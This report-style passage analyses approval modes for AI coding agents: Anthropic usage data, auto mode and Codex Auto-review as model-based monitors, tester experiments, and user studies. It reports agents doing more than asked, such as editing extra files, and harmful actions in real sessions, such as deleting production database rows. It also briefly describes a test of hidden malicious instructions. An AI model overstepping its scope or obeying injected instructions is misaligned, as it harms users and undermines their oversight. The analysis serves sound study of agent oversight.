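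Some users combine broad permission with firm limits. An appendix to *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) contains a settings file that accepts edits by default and allows every shell command, but denies web searches, common download commands and access to folders that hold passwords and keys. It also turns on a sandbox, which restricts what commands can reach. This matters because a deny rule blocks only the form of a command that it names, and the agent may be able to start the same program in another way. The settings are meant to keep interruptions few and block web access, a combination that no single mode offers.

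### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Among users who signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, with no manual approval of actions, in roughly 20% of interactive sessions. By 750 sessions, this share had risen to over 40%.

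Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from the user's message until Claude finishes, asks something or is interrupted. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

With experience, users' auto-approval about doubled and their interruptions rose by 80%. These relative increases are similar, although The Decoder concluded that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Auto-approval is also measured per session, while interruptions are measured per turn. If a session has four turns and interruptions are independent, the chance of at least one interruption per session rises from about 19% to 31%.

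Watching the agent doesn't fully replace approving its actions. A permission prompt holds a command until the user approves it, but someone who is watching has to notice a bad command in time to stop it, and deleting a folder can take less than a second.

Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. Claude classified 500,000 of them, and in 32% the user supplied technical context or corrections. Another 17% occurred because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 5% because the user had changed the requirements. Some users in the 17% were expressing a preference about time, which the effort level is meant to capture, but others may have hit a technical fault.

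Claude also stops work to ask for clarification, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more than twice as often as users interrupted it, according to the study's summary, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). These ratios don't show whether Claude asks often enough, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

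The reasons for Claude's stops are more useful for judging what a setting could replace:

- to offer a choice between approaches (35%)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- to request missing passwords or access (12%)
- to get approval or confirmation before acting (11%).

A setting could replace some questions in the first group, such as whether to retry the failing tests or look for the cause, if the answer depends on how much time or money the user wants to spend. It wouldn't help with a choice between two database designs that take equally long to build, and it can't supply a test result or a password. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the choices were of each kind, so 35% is best seen as a rough upper limit on the questions about approach that an effort level or spending cap could have answered.

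### Who reaches 750 sessions

The February study covered about 150 days after the sign-up date, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Few new users will use the product that heavily, and those who do may differ from other users from the start.

The published comparison groups sessions by how many the user had already run, and doesn't follow a fixed set of people. Suppose 1,000 people sign up, of whom 200 always use full auto-approval and 800 never do. If 40% of the first group and 15% of the second reach 750 sessions, 80 auto-approvers and 120 others remain. The share of auto-approvers would rise from 20% to 40% even though nobody changed a setting.

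This example is extreme, and some people surely loosen the setting as they gain experience. But people who found the prompts tiresome and never learned to avoid them may well have left. Others may have left because they stopped trusting the agent after it damaged something. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if people who auto-approved from the start were more likely to suffer such damage and leave.

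Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, which complicates the comparison further. Many sessions by new users therefore came from people who joined late, while everyone with 750 sessions had joined much earlier. Charting the same people's settings at their 10th, 100th and 750th sessions would avoid both problems.

Anthropic attributes the gradual rise to growing trust, but also notes that everyone started with manual approval. Part of the rise may therefore come from people who wanted to give Claude more autonomy all along and took time to set it up, much as employees in Carroll and colleagues' pension study took months to join a plan that many of them wanted. A cautious default suits beginners if their trust has to grow, but wastes their time if they are only slow to change the setting.

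Data from outside Anthropic do little to settle this. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* classed 83% of the longest Claude Code turns as having low supervision, but it defined supervision as the share of a turn during which a person was active. By that definition, someone who spends five minutes checking a 90-minute turn barely supervises it. The data also don't include approval modes.

### How many users loosen the setting

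Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, gives figures for users in general:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands by June.
- 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing the manual default, so it had a reason to stress how many people avoided prompts. Unless the counts are badly wrong, though, the share of people who change this setting is well above the 26% at which a setting beats asking in the cost model. But that threshold applies to clarifying questions, and an allow rule for "npm test" doesn't answer a clarifying question.

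The 62% includes anyone who has done either thing at least once, so a person who clicked "don't ask again" on one harmless command counts the same as someone who never sees a prompt. The session figure is a better measure of how often people work without any prompts, but it gives heavy users more weight. If 10% of users always started in bypass mode and ran three times as many sessions as everyone else, they would account for the whole 25%. Anthropic also doesn't report how many of these sessions ran in a container or on another isolated machine, where bypass mode is a reasonable choice.

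The difference between this 25% and the 40% from February does not show that users became more cautious. The February figure covers only very experienced users and counts sessions without manual approval, while the later one covers all users and counts only the mode in which a session began.

Many users have very broad allow rules. According to Anthropic, 5% have a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43% have one that covers an interpreter such as Python, which in practice allows nearly as much. The wording suggests that these are shares of all active users, in which case only 1.5% of users have nothing but narrow rules. If they are shares of the people who wrote rules, about 24% of all users have a broad one. Either way, a large group had given up most of Manual mode's protection, though they may still have been using that mode. Anthropic says the share was rising by about five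 percentage points every five weeks.

People have a much stronger reason to change the approval mode than the effort level. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) found that a typical session had about four turns, with around ten actions in each. If a third of those forty actions needed approval and each approval took ten seconds, the user would spend more than two minutes per session on prompts, or about eleven minutes a day at five sessions a day. A user who saves an allow rule recovers the time it took to save the next time the command comes up.

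Medium effort gave users no such reminder. People therefore seem most likely to change a setting when its default bothers them repeatedly and the control is right in front of them. Those conditions are a poor guide to how much harm a default does, so one that causes serious problems only rarely may go unchanged for months.

### Why users approve commands but reject plans

Anthropic reported in August that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its March report, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands. More allow rules should have lowered the approval rate, because they remove routine prompts and leave a larger share of unusual ones.

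Most of the paid testers in an Anthropic experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, so at least some approvals are careless. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people approve without reading, because if 97% of the commands are fine, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of them.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, but only 3% of commands. Anthropic treats this as a sign that users examine plans more closely than commands. That is probably right, but the gap exaggerates the difference because a plan contains many decisions. If a plan had sixteen independent steps and users objected to each one 3% of the time, they would object to at least one step in 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶).

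Rejecting a plan is also milder than refusing a command. The option reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user tell Claude what to change, so someone who likes most of a plan would still choose it. If a user refuses a command without adding a comment, Claude Code stops the turn, so a user with a small doubt may approve the command to keep the work going.

The prompts also differ in what they show. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that plans give the user far more information than the single line of raw command text in most approval prompts. A developer can easily see that a plan to retry failing tests won't fix the fault, but may have no idea whether a long command with six options is safe. Users who turn on plan mode have also asked to review the approach in advance, whereas everyone in Manual mode gets command prompts whether they want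 them or not.

The June study suggests another reason for the gap. It used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It divided them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, and what would count as finished) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, and which commands to run). On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions.

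Permission prompts therefore mainly cover decisions that people usually leave to Claude, while plans cover those they usually make themselves. This fits the idea that people will engage with questions about direction. The support is only indirect, because the study didn't measure how carefully people answered, and it relied on a model to judge from the transcript who had made each decision. Anthropic also left out automated runs and sessions in third-party editors, so the 70% and 20% apply only to people who work with Claude interactively.

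The June study also shows that users can grant autonomy without changing a setting. In sessions where the user appeared to be a novice at the task, each message led to about five actions by Claude and 600 words of output. In expert sessions, each message led to twelve actions and 3,200 words. The gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work and similar value.

The study's classifier rated users' expertise partly by how precisely they framed their instructions and what they asked Claude to verify. A precise request leaves Claude less to ask about, so it can do more before it needs the user again. This expertise is specific to the task. An accountant who has never written Python can be an expert when she specifies the rules a reconciliation script must enforce, and a senior engineer can be a beginner in an unfamiliar programming language.

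That makes the number of sessions a poor guide to how much freedom an agent should have. Someone with 750 sessions may keep approval prompts off because she can spot mistakes in her own payment code. If she then asks Claude to change a cloud server she barely understands, the prompts stay off, although she is much less able to notice a mistake. In the cost model, this raises r, the chance that a saved value is wrong for the current task.

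### Preference or weariness

People who turn off approval prompts may want a more independent agent, or they may just be tired of the prompts. The usage figures look the same in both cases, but someone who is tired of prompts might still want the agent to ask before it deletes a database.

Interviews and user reports suggest that weariness plays a large part in how users set approval modes. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. The study concludes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. In February, Anthropic attributed this behaviour to trust. The practitioners' accounts show that trust isn't the only motive, but they can't show how common each motive is.

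*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 user reports, likewise found that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to choose "always allow". Auto-approval featured in 80 of the reports (28%), but if a quarter of all sessions ran without prompts, about a quarter of the reports would involve auto-approval even if it caused no extra trouble. This comparison with Anthropic's figures is rough, because the reports may not come from the same products or users.

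Weariness with prompts resembles a well-known problem in computer security. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them. It also notes that we know little about whether developers who review an agent's code carefully are as careful with the actions it asks to take. If they are, those who turn off prompts may be less careful in general, but if not, many may just prefer to check the finished code, which is what the accept-edits mode is for.

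One way to separate the motives is to reduce the number of prompts and see whether people still turn off the rest. Anthropic has reported that letting commands run unprompted inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Sandbox users should be much less likely to choose bypass mode than similar users without the sandbox if the main cause is that people are tired of prompts, but the difference should be small if they want independence for its own sake. Anthropic could test this by offering the sandbox to a random group of new users, but it hasn't published such a test.

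Permission settings also don't define the scope of a task, which practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* cared about. Several described agents that stayed inside the folder they were allowed to use but did more than they were asked. A developer who wants one test fixed may find that Claude has also rewritten four other files, all of which she had allowed it to edit. She could return to Manual mode and approve every edit, but she objects to Claude's extra work and may be happy for it to make the edits she requested without asking for approval.

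Before August, no default mode limited prompts while still asking users about serious actions. Users who wanted this had to write detailed rules, which required predicting the dangerous commands, or opt in to automatic review. Bypass mode was much less work to set up, which may partly explain its popularity.

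## Automatic review in Claude Code and Codex

In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each introduced automatic review, in which a second model decides whether to allow actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. Anthropic's version, auto mode, launched in late March on the Team plan, where administrators had to approve it first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). OpenAI followed in April with Auto-review for Codex, its coding agent. Users of both products can still switch back to manual approval.

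### One action from start to finish

Suppose the developer with the intermittent test failure starts Claude Code in auto mode. Claude reads the payment code and edits a test file without review, because fixed rules allow reading and editing inside the project folder. Her allow rule for "npm test" still applies, so Claude can also run the tests thirty times without review. It then suspects a fault in the payments database and prepares a command that would change the live copy. No fixed rule allows this, so Claude Code sends the command to the reviewing model.

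The reviewing model checks what the command would do and whether the user has authorised it. By default it blocks changes to production databases, and she asked only for working tests, so the command doesn't run. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude receives the reason for the block and the user sees a notification. Claude might then try the change on a test copy of the database, or ask her. If she did want to change the live database, she can approve the blocked action from a list so that Claude may retry it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to permission prompts, and auto mode resumes once she approves the action in the prompt.

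Whether the reviewing model allows an action depends heavily on how precisely the user has asked for it. According to Anthropic, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work on a branch, but "force-push this branch" does. If the user writes "don't push", the model blocks pushes that it would normally allow, until the user lifts the restriction. An instruction in the chat can therefore serve some of the same purposes as a setting.

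Auto mode is stricter than Manual mode for users who have added broad allow rules to avoid prompts, such as a rule allowing every command that starts with "python". Claude Code ignores these rules while auto mode is on and restores them when the user leaves it.

Codex always starts from a sandbox. The agent works freely inside it and requests approval only to go outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls automatic review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it changes the reviewer but not the sandbox.

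| Step | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with Auto-review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No review needed | Reading, edits in the project folder, actions under a narrow allow rule | Anything the sandbox permits |
| Reviewing model decides | Most other shell commands and network requests | Requests to leave the sandbox, such as edits in other folders |
| After a block | Claude gets the reason, then finds another way or asks | Codex gets the reason, then finds a safer way or asks |
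| After repeated blocks | Permission prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The turn stops after 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| User disagrees | Approves the action from a list of recent blocks | Approves one blocked action for one more try, which Auto-review checks again |

Users can also keep permission prompts for particular actions. In Claude Code, an "ask rule" can make the agent request permission for every command that publishes code, while auto mode handles other actions.

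### Three stops instead of 720

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied 7. Codex continued in a safer way after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

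They claim that Codex stops for approval roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval, which fits the illustration, where 720 approvals fall to three stops (a factor of 240). At ten seconds each, 720 approvals would take two hours. Three stops would take six minutes, even if each needed two minutes of thought.

The comparison assumes that people in manual mode approve every request individually. OpenAI (2026) notes that they can also approve a type of action for the whole session. If saved approvals had covered half of the requests, manual mode would have stopped 360 times, and the reduction would be 120-fold. Trębacz and colleagues add that the ratios depend on the kind of work, the environment and the user's sandbox settings. If the sandbox already permits the user's routine commands, fewer requests need review.

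A 99% approval rate also doesn't show that the approvals were right. The team checked the reviewer against people's decisions using requests that OpenAI employees had approved in March. A high approval rate on that sample means that Auto-review rarely holds up work that people would have allowed, but it doesn't show how Auto-review handles requests they would have refused. To test those, the team mostly used artificial cases. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the cases in which the agent tried to do something harmful that went beyond the user's request.

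The reviews themselves use tokens, which surprised at least one customer. In the OpenAI forum thread *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a user asked why Auto-review accounted for far more turns than the models the team had selected, on a dashboard that showed 12,092 turns in a month. Another user replied that they could turn it off and approve actions themselves, or loosen their rules so that fewer requests needed review. Automatic review saves the user time but uses more computing, and the person who set the approval mode may not know that it also affects the budget.

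### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic has published a more direct comparison between automatic review and people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer.

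Testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked it in 937 of the same cases (89%). In 800 cases, auto mode blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 the tester refused a command that auto mode had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped the command in 943 cases (89.6%), so a typical tester would have added almost nothing as a second check.

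Testers refused about 17% of the clearly dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That is close to the 3% of all permission prompts that Claude Code users refuse.

Some of this decline may reflect which testers reached the fiftieth prompt, since those who approve everything at once get there sooner than those who read each command. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. But about 83% of the testers approved it even at the start, which tiredness can't explain. Showing people fewer prompts would probably help, though not enough to make them careful reviewers of raw command text.

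A catch rate also means little without the false alarm rate, since a reviewer that blocked every command would score 100%. In March, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions by its employees. That figure comes from an earlier version and different data, but it suggests that the 89% catch rate doesn't come from blocking indiscriminately. When auto mode blocks a harmless action, Claude usually finds another way, and the user may lose very little.

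The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They had nothing to lose if a folder disappeared, and they didn't know which folders mattered. A developer who built a payment system might recognise at once that a command points to its live database. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. It is hard to tell which effect is larger, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own work. Even so, developers would have to catch them more than six times as often as the testers did to match auto mode.

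Anthropic doesn't explain in its account how it picked the dangerous commands. If they came from the categories that auto mode blocks by default, they gave auto mode an advantage over a person who had never seen the list.

Willison accepts that automatic review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the commands would still have run, and he would like more independent confirmation. In March he was more sceptical, writing that he wanted his coding agents to run by default in a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. He trusts those limits more than a model's judgement, and still favours keeping agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Codex combines automatic review with sandboxing.

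Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which hid malicious instructions in content that the agent would read. None of the attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. However, on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with automatic review switched off. The models resisted nearly all the attacks without it, so the test provides little evidence for automatic review.

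### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data for training and analysis. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. For severity, a 0 meant something fully reversible in the user's own workspace, a 7 meant harm to a production system, such as deleting rows from its database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

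Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of grade 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher in manual sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what gets flagged. Suppose both modes had the same total number of sessions, and serious harm occurred in 60 sessions in each mode. If the safety systems caught all the harmful sessions but flagged 950 manual sessions and 2,500 auto mode sessions overall, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe. That could happen if auto mode sessions are longer and contain more harmless actions that look suspicious. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to report the number of flagged sessions and total sessions for each mode.

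People also chose their mode, and some switch to manual approval when they work on production systems. Manual sessions may therefore have contained more serious harm because the agent had more opportunities to do things like delete rows from a production database. The comparison is still useful because it involves real projects, which the experiment lacked, but it can't show how much of the difference auto mode caused.

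Anthropic claims that, among Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Auto mode may not explain the difference, because early adopters may already have been more productive or had more work that suits a long unattended run.

A change of default is a better test because many people get the new mode without choosing it. Anthropic could compare all sessions by the same users in the weeks before and after the change, including sessions its systems had not flagged, but it has not published such a comparison.

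### The changes of default in August and October

Auto mode began as an alternative for people who would otherwise skip all permission checks. In March, Anthropic wrote that it was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. On 7 August, the company announced that auto mode would become the default, mainly because its data suggested that few people approve actions so carefully. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that the change took effect on 14 August.

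New sessions on the individual Pro and Max plans and on Team plans now start in auto mode, with different treatment for people who had made a choice:

- Users who had never set a default see a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode.
- Users who had set another default themselves may get a one-time prompt asking whether they want to switch. If they decline, their setting stays.
- Nothing changes for people with a pinned default, including teams whose administrator has set one.

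Anthropic also stopped charging these subscribers for the extra tokens that the reviews use. Enterprise customers and developers with an API key kept Manual mode at first, so that administrators had time to consider the change. From version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, auto mode is the default for interactive sessions on every plan, except in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health data law.

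This protects saved choices better than a silent change would. But a developer who never touched the setting because they liked the old default still gets the new one, as with the change of effort level in March. Vonk (2026) makes a similar point in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, although he had already moved all his own work to auto mode by June. He considers the new default a different matter because it "also applies to everyone who never thought about it".

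Anthropic hasn't published the share of users who switch back to Manual mode, which would be a useful value for f in the cost model. A low share would be hard to interpret, because auto mode, like medium effort, gives people few reminders that they can change it.

The change also affects how people learn to use the agent. Beginners used to learn what Claude does and where it goes wrong by approving its actions manually before they gave it more freedom. Hall advises users to build up some trust in coding agents before they rely on auto mode, but beginners now start in auto mode because it is the default.

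On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, safe actions go ahead and Claude looks for alternatives to risky ones. Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before the change reaches their organisations. It says it used lessons from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but notes that the published figures are only for Claude Code. Someone who uses Claude to handle email or documents takes different risks from a programmer, who can usually restore an earlier version of a file.

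### What automatic review leaves to the user

The experiment shows that automatic review beats inattentive approval, but not that it beats a well-chosen question, because testers were only shown a command that they could allow or refuse. A prompt such as "This will delete 4,000 payment records from the live system. Do you want that?" might have led to far more refusals, but neither company has published a test of such prompts against its reviewing model.

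A reviewer also can't supply missing information. If the developer asks Claude to "clean up old branches", auto mode should stop it from deleting branches on the shared server, since she may have meant only the copies on her own machine. But Claude would still have to ask which branches she wants to delete. A block like this would have prevented some of the damage in the DevOps tests by Ji and colleagues.

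According to Anthropic, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt or a skill (a set of saved instructions) explicitly relies on them. A single setting thus affects both permission prompts and clarifying questions, although a user may well want fewer permission prompts and more questions about the goal. She can get both by telling Claude in the prompt to ask before it chooses an approach, but only if she knows that auto mode discourages questions.

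Writing for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If these interruptions include clarifying questions, some of the gain may come from Claude asking fewer of them. That would save time when Claude guesses correctly but waste it when Claude spends an hour on the wrong fix, so the figure can't be taken as purely a benefit.

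Anthropic itself recommends that users review Claude's actions by hand when they make high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This may seem odd after an experiment in which people caught so little, but the advice is aimed at users who will actually read the commands. A rough calculation shows when that is worth the time. Suppose a careful developer catches 98% of dangerous commands, compared with 89% for auto mode, and needs 30 seconds per command. (The 98% and the 30 seconds are invented for illustration.) If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, checking them all pays off only when a dangerous command would waste more than about 93 hours of work:

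0.5 minutes / (0.09 × 0.001) ≈ 5,600 minutes

If she checks only changes to production, and one in 50 of those is dangerous, the threshold falls to about four and a half hours. An outage of a payment system can easily do more than that much damage. She is also more likely to keep reading the prompts if she sees five a day instead of a hundred. With an ask rule for commands that change production, she could get these prompts without switching modes.

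Some customers Vorwerck interviewed already work in a similar way. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, switches out of auto mode and checks each action himself when a session can affect production systems. Gusto found at least one blocked action in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the reviews are useful and don't slow people down, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct. Anthropic also chose which customer stories to publish, so they are weak evidence of what most users do.

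Two users want to review what Claude sends to other people, even when it poses no danger. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he switches out of auto mode and reads each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages and emails, because he doesn't like Claude to act for him when he is communicating with someone else. He had to state this preference himself, since a polite, accurate message to a colleague would pass any test for harm, but he only had to state it once.

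## Autonomy settings across different tasks and in browsing agents

Like Zhou and Magnussen, students with almost no experience of agents wanted to check messages before they were sent, but most were content to let the agent do other work unchecked. A single approval mode for all tasks can't accommodate both preferences.

### Five tasks with one agent

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can search files, browse the web and send messages. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or anything comparable. The study used invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated seven things from 1 to 5, including how well the agent had done, how much they trusted it,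 and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task | Stakes | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder of documents | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
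| Check which file to submit as a final assignment | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email drew the lowest trust and by far the strongest wish for approval, which was significantly higher than for every other task. The file check had the highest stakes, because submitting the wrong version could lower a student's marks, but it drew the weakest wish for approval.

Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone don't make people want to approve an action. They suspect that it matters more whether the action is irreversible and visible to others, but acknowledge that the two tasks differ in too many ways to be sure. They also class the file check as irreversible, but the agent only named a file, and the student still decided whether to submit it. No task had the agent take an irreversible action with high stakes, so the clearest contrast in the study is between an agent that advises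 and one that acts.

The students also agreed much more about the email than about the other tasks. An average of 4.65 means that at least 13 of the 20 gave the maximum rating. On the other four tasks, their ratings of how much they wanted to give approval had standard deviations between 1.3 and 1.5 points, which is large on a five-point scale. A preview before sending would therefore have been a good default for this group. A setting would have been more useful for file searches, where some students wanted the agent to ask first and others didn't.

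### Regret without an error

Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for when users accept the quality of an agent's work but regret that it acted without their authorisation. All 20 students in their study named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task, and 18 wanted a preview. Eight were surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file, although the schedule was useful.

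It is less clear that the agent exceeded its instructions. The task was to write and send an email, and one student acknowledged having told OpenClaw to do so but still thought it should have stopped for a review, in case there was something to add or leave out. This student might well have allowed the agent to send emails if a setup screen had offered the choice. Some people may discover that they want a check only after the agent has acted without one, so a setting chosen in advance can't record that preference.

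Pochampally and colleagues also didn't ask students to rate their regret. They inferred it from students' wish for an approval step and their written answers to a question about the most confusing or risky part of each task. The email also got the lowest success score, so some students may have wanted a preview because the draft was weak.

The small sample is a further reason for caution. All the students studied computer science at one university, and everyone did the tasks in the same order, with the email task second. The version of OpenClaw they used sent emails without showing them to the user first, so the result is partly a reaction to that design. Pochampally and colleagues expect less technical users to be at least as cautious, which is plausible, but the students had used the agent for less than an hour. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions by hand than beginners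 do, so the students might also have stopped wanting previews after a few dozen good emails.

### Choosing when the agent must ask

A user who wants previews of emails but not of file searches needs a way to set the conditions under which an agent asks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) includes this option in a framework of five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper treats the level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent could still have to consult its user at every step.

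At the fourth level, where the user is an approver, the agent plans and carries out the work itself. It involves the user only when it is stuck or needs a password or approval for a consequential action. The user can specify beforehand which actions need approval, such as anything that involves a login screen. A third-level agent also asks what the user wants. Before writing a report, it might ask what the report should contain, which is close to a clarifying question. A fourth-level agent would choose a format and ask the user to confirm it, which is close to a permission prompt.

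Most of the students seem to have wanted to be approvers for email and closer to observers for file searches. An autonomy level therefore describes an action better than a whole agent. Pochampally and colleagues drew their participants from a survey of 64 students, of whom only 6% preferred full delegation and 5% full manual control.

Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential. If the user lists them, the agent doesn't need to judge, but the user has to foresee them. Alternatively, software could detect the risky moments.

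Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, tested that alternative with 450 people in the United States. The participants supplied real personal information, including things they didn't want certain people to know. An agent then took part in a group chat on their behalf, with two simulated colleagues or relatives. Zhang and colleagues assigned each participant at random to one of three levels of autonomy:

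- no autonomy, where the participant approved or edited every message
- risk-contingent autonomy, where the agent sent messages itself but held back any that a second model flagged as sensitive
- full autonomy, where the participant could only watch.

People with the risk-contingent agent reported less concern about privacy and more trust than people who approved every message. They also felt more in control, although they made fewer decisions. Full autonomy didn't differ significantly from no autonomy on any of the main measures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant approvals tire people and undermine their sense of control. But the study took only 12 to 15 minutes, so tiredness may not be the main reason. A request for approval may stand out more when the other messages have gone through without one.

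The evidence that selective requests help people notice leaks is weaker. With the risk-contingent agent, 68% of participants recognised that it had revealed sensitive information, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who could only watch. These groups seem to have had about 50 people each, because the three rates average to the 62.7% that Zhang and colleagues report for the 150 participants whose agent could use all their information. The six-point lead over those who approved every message would then be a difference of three people, which could easily be chance.

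The detector also missed about one in six of the messages that revealed something sensitive, and a risk-contingent agent sends those without asking. The detector raised only three false alarms in 2,250 messages, so a more cautious one might be worth a few more interruptions.

The same experiment tested something much closer to a setting. Some participants' agents could use only the information that the participant hadn't marked as private. This lowered privacy concern by 1.39 in the statistical model, compared with an agent that could use everything. Risk-contingent autonomy lowered it by 0.79, compared with no autonomy. The restriction also made people more willing to use the agent, while risk-contingent autonomy had no significant effect on willingness. A choice made once in advance can thus reassure people more than well-timed requests. However, the researchers showed every participant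 the form for marking information as private and paid them to complete the study, so everyone made the choice. In real products, the main weakness of settings is that people often don't use them.

### Predicting what users will permit

An agent can also avoid repeated requests by learning from a user's earlier answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this with 203 people recruited online in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. Participants imagined they were training a personal assistant and decided whether it could share particular data, such as a passport or a list of favourite films, with the tools that handled their requests. They could answer "always", "yes, but ask next time", "no, but ask next time" or "never".

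On average, participants chose "always" for 34% of the data that a request needed and "never" for 11%. For the other 55%, they wanted the assistant to ask again, even though a permanent answer took no more effort. Some may not have trusted an assistant they had only imagined. But the result suggests that people sometimes answer one request at a time even when they have noticed a more convenient option.

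Preferences also varied by subject. Participants chose "always" for 56% of requests about entertainment but only 22% of those about finance. Only 8.9% of participants had consistent preferences in every area they saw, so one setting for all data would fit few people exactly. One setting per area would work well for entertainment and smart-home devices, where about 85% of participants would either allow everything or refuse everything. In shopping, finance and travel, only 32% to 44% would. For example, someone might let a banking tool see their savings goal but not their social security number.

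Wu and colleagues predicted the answers with a language model that was given each person's earlier decisions, age group, education and attitudes to privacy. They combined this with collaborative filtering, a technique used in film and shopping recommendations that draws on the choices of people with similar records. The combined system was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident.

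The system was right 66.9% of the time without any of a person's earlier decisions, and 77.7% of the time with decisions from one to four requests. But about 69% of the answers in the test were "always", so a program that allowed everything would have been right more often than the system was without history. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish sharing too much from sharing too little. With the full history, the system wrongly allowed sharing in 15% of the cases where the user had answered "never", whereas a program that allowed everything would have done so in all of them.

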